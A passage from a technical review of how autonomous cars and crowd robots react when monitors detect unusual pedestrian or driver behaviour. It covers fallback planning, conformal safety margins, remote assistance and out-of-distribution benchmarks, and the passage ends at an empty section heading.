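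If the alarm came half a second later, the gap would be 11.4 m and the car would still be moving at about 4 m/s when it reached the runner. A sequential test with a delay of 1.75 seconds would raise its alarm when the runner was less than 2 m away.

Even with the timely alarm, braking alone would not have prevented a collision in the simulation, because the runner would come within the 2 m limit a fifth of a second after the car stopped. The simulated car can also steer away or reverse, at up to 20 m/s, but a real car often has another one behind it. Still, a person who runs into a stationary car at 4.5 m/s is much less likely to die than one who collides with a moving car at a combined 14.5 m/s. The simulation counts both as collisions, so its results don't reflect this benefit of braking.

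### Why a robot in a crowd may freeze

In a crowd, a robot that must stay outside every pedestrian's reachable set soon has nowhere to go. A pedestrian walking briskly at 2 m/s can reach any point within 6 m in three seconds, which is a circle of 113 m². On a pavement with someone every few metres, these circles overlap and cover everything. Standing still also breaks the rule, because anyone within 6 m could walk into the robot. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback may be too cautious in dense scenes.

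Assuming a lower top speed for people would shrink the circles, but they would then exclude runners, whom the fallback is meant to handle. A weaker rule could require only that the robot has stopped by the time anyone could reach it. A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in 0.75 seconds and 0.6 m. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, so the robot could keep moving as long as nobody was within about 2.1 m. Under this rule, people may still bump into the stationary robot, which is acceptable for a small delivery robot but less so for a car standing on a railway crossing.

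A robot can also widen its margins gradually instead of switching all at once, as *CoCoNav* (2026) does for a four-legged robot in crowds.

### Changing the predictor instead

Another response is to keep the controller and replace the doubtful forecast with a cruder one. *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) pairs a neural network with a predictor that treats each driver as a planner who wants to make progress, follow their lane and avoid collisions. This predictor learns from recordings how much weight drivers give to each aim, then outputs the path that best serves those aims.

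Both predictors used 10 time steps of real driving to forecast the next 30. On driving like the training data, the network was more accurate, with average errors of 0.36 to 0.53 m, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 m for the planning-based predictor. Sun and colleagues then tested both on roundabout exits missing from the training data, on new road layouts, and with noise added to the observed positions. They also tested several rules for switching from the network to the planning-based predictor. The table gives the average displacement error under each shift.

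| Forecast | New exits | New roads | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2.96 m | 1.69 m | 7.09 m |
| Planning-based only | 0.80 m | 1.06 m | 1.04 m |
| Switch when five networks disagree | 1.27 m | 0.94 m | 2.27 m |
| Switch when a classifier rejects the forecast | 0.68 m | 0.74 m | 1.06 m |
| Switch after checking 5 steps | 0.82 m | 0.85 m | 1.52 m |
| Switch after checking 30 steps | 0.62 m | 0.64 m | 0.90 m |

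Disagreement among the five networks was the weakest rule in all three tests, because they often agreed on the same wrong path. The classifier did much better, although its training examples contained none of these shifts. It had learned from the network's worst errors on ordinary data, and Sun and colleagues think it learned to recognize obvious signs of a bad forecast, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. It would probably miss a forecast that is wrong but plausible.

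The last two rules compare the forecast with what the driver then does. The 30-step version identified bad forecasts with 100% accuracy, but 30 steps is the full length of the forecast, so by then the robot can no longer use it. Its results are therefore an upper limit on what switching could achieve. The 5-step version waits half a second in these recordings, which is practical, but its accuracy on ordinary driving fell to between 52% and 75%.

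The shifts involved unfamiliar roads or noisy observations, not strange behaviour. A predictor that assumes sensible drivers should cope well with unfamiliar roads, where the drivers were still behaving normally. It could make things worse with the charging pedestrian, because it would forecast that the person avoids the car. Switching predictors is therefore a better response to a new place than to a dangerous person, but the robot can't tell which it faces if its monitor raises the same alarm for both. Sun and colleagues also measured only forecasts, not how a car would drive with them.

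### Keeping a way out before the alarm

SODA-MPC looks for a cautious plan only after an alarm, when one may no longer exist. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that always has a workable fallback plan. Their monitor checks a camera-based estimate of the robot's own position rather than a trajectory predictor, but the robot faces the same problem of responding in time.

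The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the component that failed. For a delivery drone, this might be every state in which it has landed away from a road. At each time step, the controller computes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed time, despite wind and tolerable errors in the position estimate. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the drone can still follow either one after taking it. If an alarm comes, the drone can switch to the fallback plan from the previous step.

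In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side. With a second controller, the drone flew normally, looked for a landing site only after its camera had failed, and came down on the road.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone also simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway and steering by camera. Its neural network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the test runs added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used reconstruction error as its score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They set the threshold with 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even when the bound was 5%. With a 10% bound, the aircraft never left the runway. In over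 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

These results are better than any for unusual human behaviour, but the task was easier because heavy weather changes the whole image and a stopped aircraft on an empty runway is safe.

How much a robot must slow down for this guarantee depends on what its fallback must handle. A car that must always be able to stop before a crossing can maintain 10 m/s until it is about 8 m away. A car that must always be able to escape from anyone who might start running at 4.5 m/s is restricted nearly as much as the car that used only reachable sets. Some risk from sudden attacks seems unavoidable if a car is to make progress through a city.

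### Choosing between several fallbacks

A robot with several possible fallbacks needs time to choose the right one. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast monitor and a slow one. The fast monitor checks whether the scene resembles anything the robot has recorded before. If it does not, the slow monitor, a large language model, assesses whether the novelty is dangerous and selects a fallback. Meanwhile, the controller keeps every fallback feasible, usually by slowing the robot down.

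In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model had selected. With Fallback-Safe MPC, which does not allow for the time the model takes to answer, it succeeded in 23% of flights, and with a planner that started looking for a fallback after the alarm, it succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. On the team's hardware, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. A car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 190 m in that time, so it would in effect have to stop and wait for the answer.

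*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does the slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal operation, a model that processes images searches for places to stop, such as an empty roof for a drone or a free road shoulder for a car, and stores their positions. Another model lists hazards to avoid on the way. On a real drone, finding places took 5.8 seconds and listing hazards took between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the drone needed 0.01 seconds to check for hazards and 1.3 seconds to plan a path.

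A hovering drone can easily wait 1.3 seconds, but a car at 10 m/s travels 13 m in that time, so it would have to start braking before it had a destination. Pulling over through moving traffic is a harder problem. To reach a shoulder across a busy lane, a car has to forecast the traffic in that lane, and the alarm may have been about the predictor that does this. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles and merging into moving traffic to future work.

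### Stopping and calling a person

Commercial robotaxis have a simpler fallback. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they are uncertain.

A remote helper usually advises the car rather than driving it. At Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, helpers can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path, as Gizmodo reported. Only a special team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This arrangement suits a car that has already stopped, but it can't help when a person will reach the car in two seconds.

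Help can also be slow when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Stopped robotaxis blocked the road, and some blocked one another. Waymo then told its fleet to pull over, and later announced an update to make the cars cross such junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive reported.

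A monitor for unusual behaviour could cause the same problem as dark traffic lights. Snow, a street festival or an evacuation can make everyone in a city behave unusually, and every car would then raise its alarm at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). If more than about 2% of the fleet needs help at once, some cars have to wait. A company that staffs for the average number of alarms will therefore have too few assistants during these events.

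Little is known about how well remote help works in ordinary conditions. Seven companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey in 2026, but none disclosed how often people intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim.

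### When stopping is the danger

A stopped car can block a fire engine or stand in a junction while traffic approaches from the side. After the San Francisco power failure, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis in an earthquake or fire. The failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote helpers need to connect to the cars.

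Hard braking after an alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a robot car is travelling at 10 m/s and another car follows 10 m behind at the same speed. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robot car also brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits it at nearly 8 m/s. If the robot car brakes at 3 m/s², the second car never comes closer than about 3 m. But gentler braking doubles the robot car's braking distance from 8.3 to 16.7 m, so it is the right response only when the danger ahead is uncertain or still some way off.

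The fallback's behavior matters because most alarms in ordinary traffic will be false. With a false alarm every five seconds, as in the crossing, a car that braked hard each time would be far more dangerous than one without a monitor. SODA-MPC partly avoids this problem because its fallback changes what the car must avoid rather than making it brake. If the pedestrian is far away, the pedestrian's reachable set may hardly affect the car's next five steps.

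### Switching back

SODA-MPC goes back to using its forecasts as soon as one check gives a normal score, so a false alarm may last only 0.21 seconds. This was safe in the crossing because, once the monitor had detected a charging pedestrian, it raised an alarm at every later check.

Other monitors give less steady scores. With Trajectron++, many individual scores for charging pedestrians fell below the threshold. A car that re-checked the score at every step would keep returning to a forecast it had just rejected. If the car instead treated a pedestrian as abnormal for as long as they were in view after one alarm, it would detect more dangerous pedestrians, but each false alarm would last for the rest of the encounter.

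A compromise is to wait for several normal scores in a row before returning to the forecast. Suppose a monitor misses an abnormal pedestrian at a tenth of its checks, and the misses are independent. Under the rule in SODA-MPC, the car would wrongly return to the forecast at one check in ten. If it waited for three normal scores, the chance of three misses in a row would be only one in a thousand. However, each false alarm would last three times as long. In the ten ordinary crossings, the car would have been in its cautious mode for up to 13% of the checks instead of 4.4%. Waiting seems worthwhile, since a mistaken return can cause a collision and a longer false alarm usually delays the car by a second or less.

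Fallback-Safe MPC never switches back to normal operation after an alarm. This is sensible for an aircraft that has lost its view of the runway, but impractical for a robotaxi, which would abandon its trip after every false alarm. The system with the language model resumes normal operation if the model classifies the anomaly as harmless. In a written test with an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 10% of harmless situations and 89% of dangerous ones, so it would have let the aircraft continue in about one dangerous situation in nine.

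The fallback can also prolong the alarm that triggered it. People walk around a stationary car, wave it on or step in front of it, and drivers behind it pull out to overtake. If the training data contain little of this, these reactions to the stopped car may keep the score high long after the original cause has gone. If the car can resume normal driving only once the score returns to normal, it would then stay stopped until a remote helper intervenes.

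## Widening safety margins when behaviour shifts

A robot can keep using its forecasts and leave more room around them as they get worse, instead of discarding them and switching controllers after an alarm. If it reacts by mistake, it then takes a slightly wider detour rather than stopping. It is difficult to decide how much room is enough before the next error occurs.

### Regions of fixed size

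The SPDE controller, which collided with the charging pedestrian in the simulated crossing, surrounds each forecast position with a circle of fixed size, called a prediction region. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction to choose a radius $C_\tau$ for each number of steps ahead from the predictor's errors on recorded trajectories. The planner then keeps the robot's position $x_\tau$ far enough from the forecast $\hat p_\tau$:

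$$\lVert x_\tau-\hat p_\tau\rVert\ge d+C_\tau,$$

where $d$ is the required clearance.

Lindemann and colleagues want their regions to cover a whole run with 95% probability, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the steps. With 30 steps, each region may fail only 0.17% of the time, so with 1,500 calibration trajectories its radius is the second-largest recorded error. Regions chosen this way tend to be too wide. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test runs (99.6%) stayed inside all their regions, although the target was 95%. At a simulated crossroads with four pedestrians, the car came too close to someone in one of 100 runs.

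In both tests, the same simulator produced the calibration and test pedestrians, as the guarantee requires. The guarantee also requires that the robot's motion does not change how others move. Lindemann and colleagues expect that to hold approximately for a car that drives conservatively.

### Adjusting the region after each hit or miss

Adaptive conformal prediction, which set the safety margin in the monitor of Lin and colleagues, can also set the size of these regions. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in 2021. In the version that Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use for crowds, the radius $r$ follows

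$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\gamma\,(m_t-\alpha),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. (A miss here means a position outside its region, not a danger without an alarm.) With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.5 m, each miss adds 0.45 m and each hit removes 0.05 m. Suppose a pedestrian speeds up at the second of these five steps:

| Step | Radius | Forecast error | Result | Next radius |
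|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.3 m | Hit | 0.45 m |
| 2 | 0.45 m | 0.9 m | Miss | 0.90 m |
| 3 | 0.90 m | 1.2 m | Miss | 1.35 m |
| 4 | 1.35 m | 1.3 m | Hit | 1.30 m |
| 5 | 1.30 m | 1.2 m | Hit | 1.25 m |

It takes nine hits to cancel one miss, so the radius stops drifting only when about one step in ten is a miss.

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) adjust the percentile instead of the radius. They keep the last 30 errors and set the radius to the one whose rank matches the current permitted error rate. In their worked example this rate is 4.95%, and a hit raises it to 4.954%. At either value, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors. A miss would lower the rate by 0.076 percentage points, so it would take 23 misses in a row to change the rank. With these settings, nearly all of the adaptation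 comes from replacing old errors with new ones.

A large step size follows sudden changes but makes the radius fluctuate in normal conditions. Yao and colleagues avoid choosing one. For each pedestrian and each number of steps ahead, they run several copies of the rule with different step sizes and pick among them at random, favouring those that have recently matched the errors best. (The loss they print for this comparison would favour regions that are too small, probably because its two penalties are swapped.)

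### What the long-run average leaves open

Adding up the changes in the radius over $T$ steps gives the average miss rate exactly:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t=\alpha+\frac{r_{T+1}-r_1}{\gamma T}.$$

If no forecast is ever wrong by more than 6 m, a region with a radius larger than 6 m never misses, so the radius in the example can't grow past 6.45 m. The miss rate can then exceed its target by at most about $12/T$, even if people react to the robot.

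The average error rate does not limit the risk at any particular moment. A rule that made the prediction region infinite nine times out of ten and empty the tenth time would exactly meet a 10% error target. A robot has to be safe at each step, so Rahaman and colleagues object to adaptive methods.

In practice, the misses cluster just after behaviour changes. In the simulated crossing, the pedestrian's distance from the old forecast grows by about 4.6 m per second after the turn. With ten updates a second, the example rule widens its region by at most 4.5 m per second. A region that starts at 0.5 m would miss the pedestrian nine times in a row during the first second, when less than two seconds remain before a collision. It would take about 80 later hits to bring the average miss rate back to 10%, which is far too late to help avoid the collision.

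*CoCoNav* combines an adaptive rule with a check on each plan. Its planner may propose a path that cuts through a region, because forbidding this could leave the robot with no plan at all. A second step compares the path with the regions. If the path fails, the robot tries a small set of manoeuvres, such as holding its speed, slowing down or turning while braking, and it brakes straight to a stop if none of them passes. The long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone is then at most

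$$\delta+r_T+(\text{share of steps with a lost pedestrian or no verified action}),$$

where $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $r_T$ is an allowance that tends to zero. The bound counts the steps at which the method could not verify anything, which many guarantees simply assume away. However, $r_T$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\log T$, so halving its value after 1,000 steps takes a million steps.

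### Tracking how well a model explains a person

An older approach uses Bayesian inference to decide how far to trust a model of a person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues introduced it in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). The model assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goal. If $Q(x,u)$ is the cost to a person at position $x$ of taking action $u$, then

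$$P(u\mid x,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,Q(x,u)}.$$

The number $\beta$ expresses confidence in the model. When it is large, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is zero, all actions are equally likely. The robot assigns a probability to each of several values of $\beta$ and updates these probabilities after every observed action:

$$P(\beta\mid u)\propto P(u\mid x,\beta)\,P(\beta).$$

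Suppose a pedestrian can step in eight directions. At high confidence, the model gives straight ahead a probability of 90% and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining seven. At zero confidence, each direction gets 12.5%. The robot starts 90% sure that high confidence is the right setting. If the person then takes three steps in an unexpected direction, this falls to 51% after the first step, 11% after the second and 1% after the third. The predicted chance of a step straight ahead drops from 82% to 14%, and the forecast spreads across all eight directions.

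This can be faster than the adaptive rule because it uses how improbable each action was, not only whether the person left a region. It also works in reverse, so three ordinary steps would bring the robot's belief in the high value back to 83%.

However, the forecast spreads evenly in all directions rather than towards the danger. Even when a person is deliberately running at the car, it gives only about a one in eight chance that their next step will be towards it. A planner that ignores unlikely positions could therefore leave too little room. Lindemann and colleagues note that such methods give no valid safety guarantee without strong assumptions about the predictor or the people.

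### Regions that hold for a stated amount of shift

Robust conformal prediction makes the region large enough for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. One common distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determines the delay of the CUSUM test. Suppose a region contains the true position in a share $c$ of calibration cases. If the new distribution is within a divergence $\varepsilon$, the coverage can fall at worst to the smallest $z$ that satisfies

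$$z\log\frac{z}{c}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-c}\le\varepsilon.$$

To guarantee 80% coverage, developers set $z=80\%$ and solve for $c$. A divergence of 0.04 requires a region that covers 90% of ordinary cases, 0.14 requires 95%, and 0.43 requires 99%.

The guarantee covers the worst distribution at that distance, so it is usually more cautious than the actual distribution requires. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed and their mean rises by one standard deviation, a divergence of 0.5. The ordinary 80% radius is 0.84 standard deviations above the old mean. Covering 80% of errors after this shift would take a radius 1.84 standard deviations above the old mean, but the robust radius is 2.46 above it.

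Large shifts leave no usable region because the required radius becomes infinite. With 100 calibration examples and an 80% target, this happens once the divergence exceeds about 0.43. The divergence is infinite if the new errors include values that had zero probability under the old distribution, which can happen when a pedestrian does something that never appears in the recordings. Developers must also choose $\varepsilon$ before they know how far behaviour will shift.

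### Widening only around outliers

Robust regions around every agent can leave a car with nowhere to drive. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, therefore applied them only to agents that behave unexpectedly:

1. Compare each agent's current position with earlier forecasts of it.
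2. If the error exceeds a conformal threshold, flag the agent as an outlier.
3. For a flagged agent, estimate how far its errors have shifted from the calibration errors.
4. Replace its ordinary region with a robust one for that amount of shift.

One trajectory is too little data to estimate a distribution, so step 3 uses a rule of thumb. It assumes that agents near the car react to it and are harder to predict, and it multiplies the calibration errors by

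$$\frac{1}{1-0.2\,e^{-d^2/(2\cdot 8^2)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the car in metres. The factor is 1.25 at most, 1.14 at 8 m and 1.01 at 20 m. It depends only on distance, so an agent that hesitates and one that charges get the same extra room. The resulting region holds for the assumed shift, which may be much smaller than the real one.

Prashar tested the method in a traffic simulator based on the nuScenes recordings, with other vehicles' speeds changed by up to 20% and new vehicles appearing near the car every four seconds. The regions were meant to contain 80% of true positions. A failure was any time step when the car was in a collision or off the road.

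| Regions | Coverage | Average radius | Average minimum distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Robust for outliers only | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Robust for everyone, large shift assumed | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

The widest regions had the best coverage but the most failures. When there were vehicles on both sides of the car, these regions left it no path between the vehicles, and it often drove off the road. Widening the regions only around outliers gave the fewest failures, but the failure rate was still very high at 16%, and coverage stayed below the target.

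The outlier test was not selective. Prashar tuned it to flag about a fifth of agents in normal traffic, and it flagged 31% in the altered traffic. That would make it useless as a trigger for an emergency stop, but here a false alarm typically widens one region by a few centimetres.

### Calibrating on generated data

Rahaman and colleagues generate calibration data that suit the current conditions, so that a robust region has less shift to cover. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates how behaviour has changed. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data, learns how the predictor's errors depend on this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates errors for that value and calculates a conformal radius from them. It then adds a margin for the difference between generated and real errors,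 which developers estimate from a small set of real data.

They tested this on a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents. Across ten test environments, the agents moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations lay further to the side in each successive environment. They measured the agents' average sideways speed. Five of the environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. With the added margin, the regions met their 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and safety was nearly perfect. When the robot planned its whole path at the start, fixed regions led to frequent safety violations, and using generated data without the margin also led to some violations. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even when coverage was poor.

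Generating the 500 to 1,000 errors needed for a radius raised the computing time per plan from 0.04 seconds to as much as 0.5 seconds, but the simulated car has to replan every 0.125 seconds. Like a sequential test that combines errors from many agents, the method is better suited to changes that affect everyone than to one person's strange behaviour. The model may never have generated errors for such behaviour.

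### When the robot causes the shift

A wider margin changes how the robot moves, and other agents may move differently in response. The errors used to set the margin then no longer represent the situation. Adaptive rules correct for this on average, whatever its cause, but fixed and robust regions need new calibration data, and recalibrating with those data changes the robot's behaviour again.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until the margins stop changing. The robot runs with its current margins, records how others behave, computes new margins from the errors and moves most of the way towards them. Binny and Dixit prove that this process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1: how much others' behaviour changes when the margins change, and how much the calibrated margins change when behaviour changes.

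For example, suppose calibration gives a margin of 0.4 m plus 0.5 times the margin the robot is currently using. If the robot starts with no margin and adopts each result in full, its margin grows to 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75 m, and approaches 0.80 m. If the multiplier were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the margin would grow to 0.40, 0.88 and 1.46 m, and would keep growing without limit.

The proof also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the margin. A pedestrian at a kerb either waits or crosses, so a small change in how the car approaches can change the person's whole path. These abrupt changes may average out across many pedestrians, but nobody appears to have measured how sensitive people's behaviour in traffic is to the margin.

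Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that predict and avoid one another. In the tests with two vehicles, only one used margins, and the limit on true positions falling outside its regions was 15%. In the tests with three, all of them used margins, and the limit was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Calibration | Two vehicles: outside region | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: outside region | Collisions | Success |
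|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35% | 24.5% |
| Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, predictor also retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too narrow with three vehicles but far too wide with two. The extra width sometimes left the two vehicles deadlocked. Developers therefore can't correct for the robot's influence by always adding a little extra room. Repeated calibration brought the error rate close to the target in both tests. But when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again, so a margin that has stopped changing may not be stable.

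Their guarantee applies only once the process has converged, so the robot has none while it is still collecting data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guarantee safety in every round. They start with a radius known to be safe, such as 2 m, and shrink it cautiously. If $r_j$ is the current radius and $q_j$ is the radius that the latest data support, the next one must satisfy

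$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1}-r_j\rvert .$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how far others' paths can move for each metre the radius changes. If the current radius is 2 m, the data support 0.8 m and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the next radius is 1.04 m. The extra 0.24 m covers any change in behaviour that the smaller radius might cause. If the data still support 0.8 m in the following round, the radius falls to 0.85 m.

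This update rule requires $\kappa < 1$, and the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa < 1/3$. In a test with a simulated car and pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, which the predictor did not account for. The radius settled near 0.78 m, and the regions maintained their 90% coverage throughout. When the car instead used each newly calibrated radius without the extra allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. These pedestrians always moved away from the car, so those who left the region did not necessarily get closer to the car.

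A second test, with one quadcopter among five others, used a $\kappa$ of 0.6, which the convergence proof does not cover. The radius still shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. None of the methods, including the simpler ones, had a collision, so this test shows a benefit in efficiency but not in safety.

Each round in the car test used 1,000 runs with the same plan. A robotaxi company could collect that many encounters, but it would have to repeat the process whenever a software update changed how its cars drive. It would also need a trustworthy value of $\kappa$ for real pedestrians.

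### Crowd navigation when people behave differently

Yao and colleagues tested adaptive regions in simulated crowds of 20 people in a square 12 m wide. The robot had a top speed of 1 m/s and had to reach a goal without touching anyone. They trained the robot's control network by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties. The network received the size of each adaptive region as an input, and the training limited how far the robot could intrude into the regions.

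They then changed the crowd in three ways, letting a fifth of the people walk at up to 2 m/s, replacing the rule simulated people use to avoid each other, or making people walk in tight groups. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and then the collision rate, averaged over three training runs. CrowdNav++ is an earlier learned controller.

| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | New network, no regions | Regions as input only | Regions as input and limit |
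|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86%, 14% | 93%, 7% | 94%, 6% | 97%, 3% |
| Some people faster | 73%, 27% | 74%, 26% | 77%, 23% | 87%, 13% |
| Different avoidance rule | 92%, 8% | 96%, 4% | 97%, 3% | 99%, 1% |
| Tight groups | 82%, 18% | 71%, 29% | 83%, 17% | 94%, 6% |

All four controllers did better with the different avoidance rule than in the crowd they had trained on, so a shift does not always make the robot's task harder. Faster people were the most dangerous change. Even the best controller then collided in about one run in eight, more than four times as often as in the training crowd.

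Giving the network the uncertainty of the forecasts helped only a little when people walked faster. Most of the improvement came from also limiting intrusions during training. This made the robot more cautious everywhere. Even in the familiar crowd, it took about 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 12.9 for the version without regions. Yao and colleagues did not compare it with a controller trained to respect regions of fixed size, so some of the benefit may come from general caution rather than from widening the regions at the right moment.

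The choice of predictor hardly affected the robot's success rate. When the regions surrounded forecasts that assumed each person would keep the same velocity, the robot succeeded in 87% of runs with faster people and 95% of runs with groups. With the learned predictor, it succeeded in 87% and 94%.

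## What the measured false alarm and miss rates show

The error rates of a robot's monitor determine how often the robot responds needlessly or too late, whether it responds by widening its margins, switching controllers or calling for help. The published rates can't be ranked, because each study created unfamiliar behaviour in its own way and counted a different kind of case.

| Study | How the test made a shift | Unit of counting | One reported rate |
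|---|---|---|---|
| De Vita and colleagues | Cities and weather missing from training | Scene | AUROC 71% |
| De Vita and colleagues | Left turns removed from training | Trajectory | AUROC 70% |
| Guo and Su | Recorded positions moved by 0.5 m on average | Not specified | 24% false alarms when catching 95% |
| Contreras and colleagues | Pedestrian scripted to run at the car | One check, every 0.21 s | 8.7% misses |
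| Farid and colleagues | Person marked harmful forecast errors | Forecast window | 7.9% misses |

The two miss rates measure different failures. In the simulated crossing, every miss was a late detection. In the test by Farid and colleagues, a miss was a harmful error that the monitor never flagged during the window.

### How each test creates a shift

Tests with new cities use real traffic, but they label every scene from those cities as OOD, whatever the drivers do. If a car in Tel Aviv drives straight ahead at a steady speed and the monitor raises no alarm, the test counts a miss, although the predictor may predict that car's motion well.

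Removing a manoeuvre from the training data bases the OOD label on behaviour, but the resulting predictor is weaker than one a company would use. When De Vita and colleagues removed trajectories with a top speed above the median, about half of normal traffic became OOD.

Small displacements chosen to make a predictor fail, as in the tests by Guo and Su, favour monitors that watch prediction errors.

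Contreras and colleagues had every abnormal pedestrian make the same change at the same moment. Their test measures how fast a monitor reacts to a sudden, extreme change, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would respond to a cyclist who slowly drifts out of a lane.

Human labels come closest to what a robot needs, but they depend on the labeller's judgement. In one example from Farid and colleagues, the labeller marked a window because agents that were forecast to slow down or stop came very close to the car. In another, the labeller did not mark a window in which agents were forecast to turn into the car's lane but didn't. That error can make a car brake unnecessarily, so another labeller might have marked the window.

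### What Shifts and SafeShift hold out

The Shifts recordings contain 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. *Shifts* (2021), the paper that introduced them, defines a standard split whose training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The split excludes Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow, so all the shifted scenes in the final test come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Results on this test therefore can't show whether a monitor notices bad weather in a familiar city.

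Yandex picked more scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes, so the normal scenes are harder than everyday driving and probably more difficult to tell from the shifted ones. Yandex also discarded scenes in which agents collided or accelerated impossibly fast, because these usually indicate a sensor fault, but this may have removed some real crashes.

The shift raised the average error of a five-network ensemble's best forecast from 0.78 m to 1.01 m, but the ensemble's uncertainty separated shifted scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of only 52%. *Shifts* also tested ensembles on weather forecasting and on translating informal English, where the AUROC was about 80%, so the low figure for driving is partly due to the task. The paper suggests that human motion is so random everywhere that uncertainty is high even in familiar scenes.

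In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) held out dangerous scenes instead of distant cities. They scored about 170,000 scenes from Waymo's public recordings for danger, using measures such as speed, hard braking and time to collision. They also calculated what would have happened if a driver had kept the same speed along the lane, as a distracted person might, while everyone else moved as recorded. A scene where someone braked early can therefore get a high score even though nothing dangerous happened. The highest-scoring 20% of scenes became the OOD test set.

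The average displacement error of MTR, a leading predictor, rose only from 0.72 m on familiar scenes to 0.74 m on the dangerous ones. But collisions between a predicted path and the true paths of other agents rose from 0.044 to 0.100 per prediction. Some of this increase comes from the scenes themselves, since even the recorded paths overlapped more than three times as often in the dangerous scenes. When Stoler and colleagues split the scenes by road layout instead, the displacement error rose by the same 0.02 m, but predicted collisions fell.

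A sequential test on displacement error would have almost nothing to detect in the dangerous scenes. Stoler and colleagues tested only predictors, but their data split would be a more relevant test for monitors than a change of city.

### What AUROC hides

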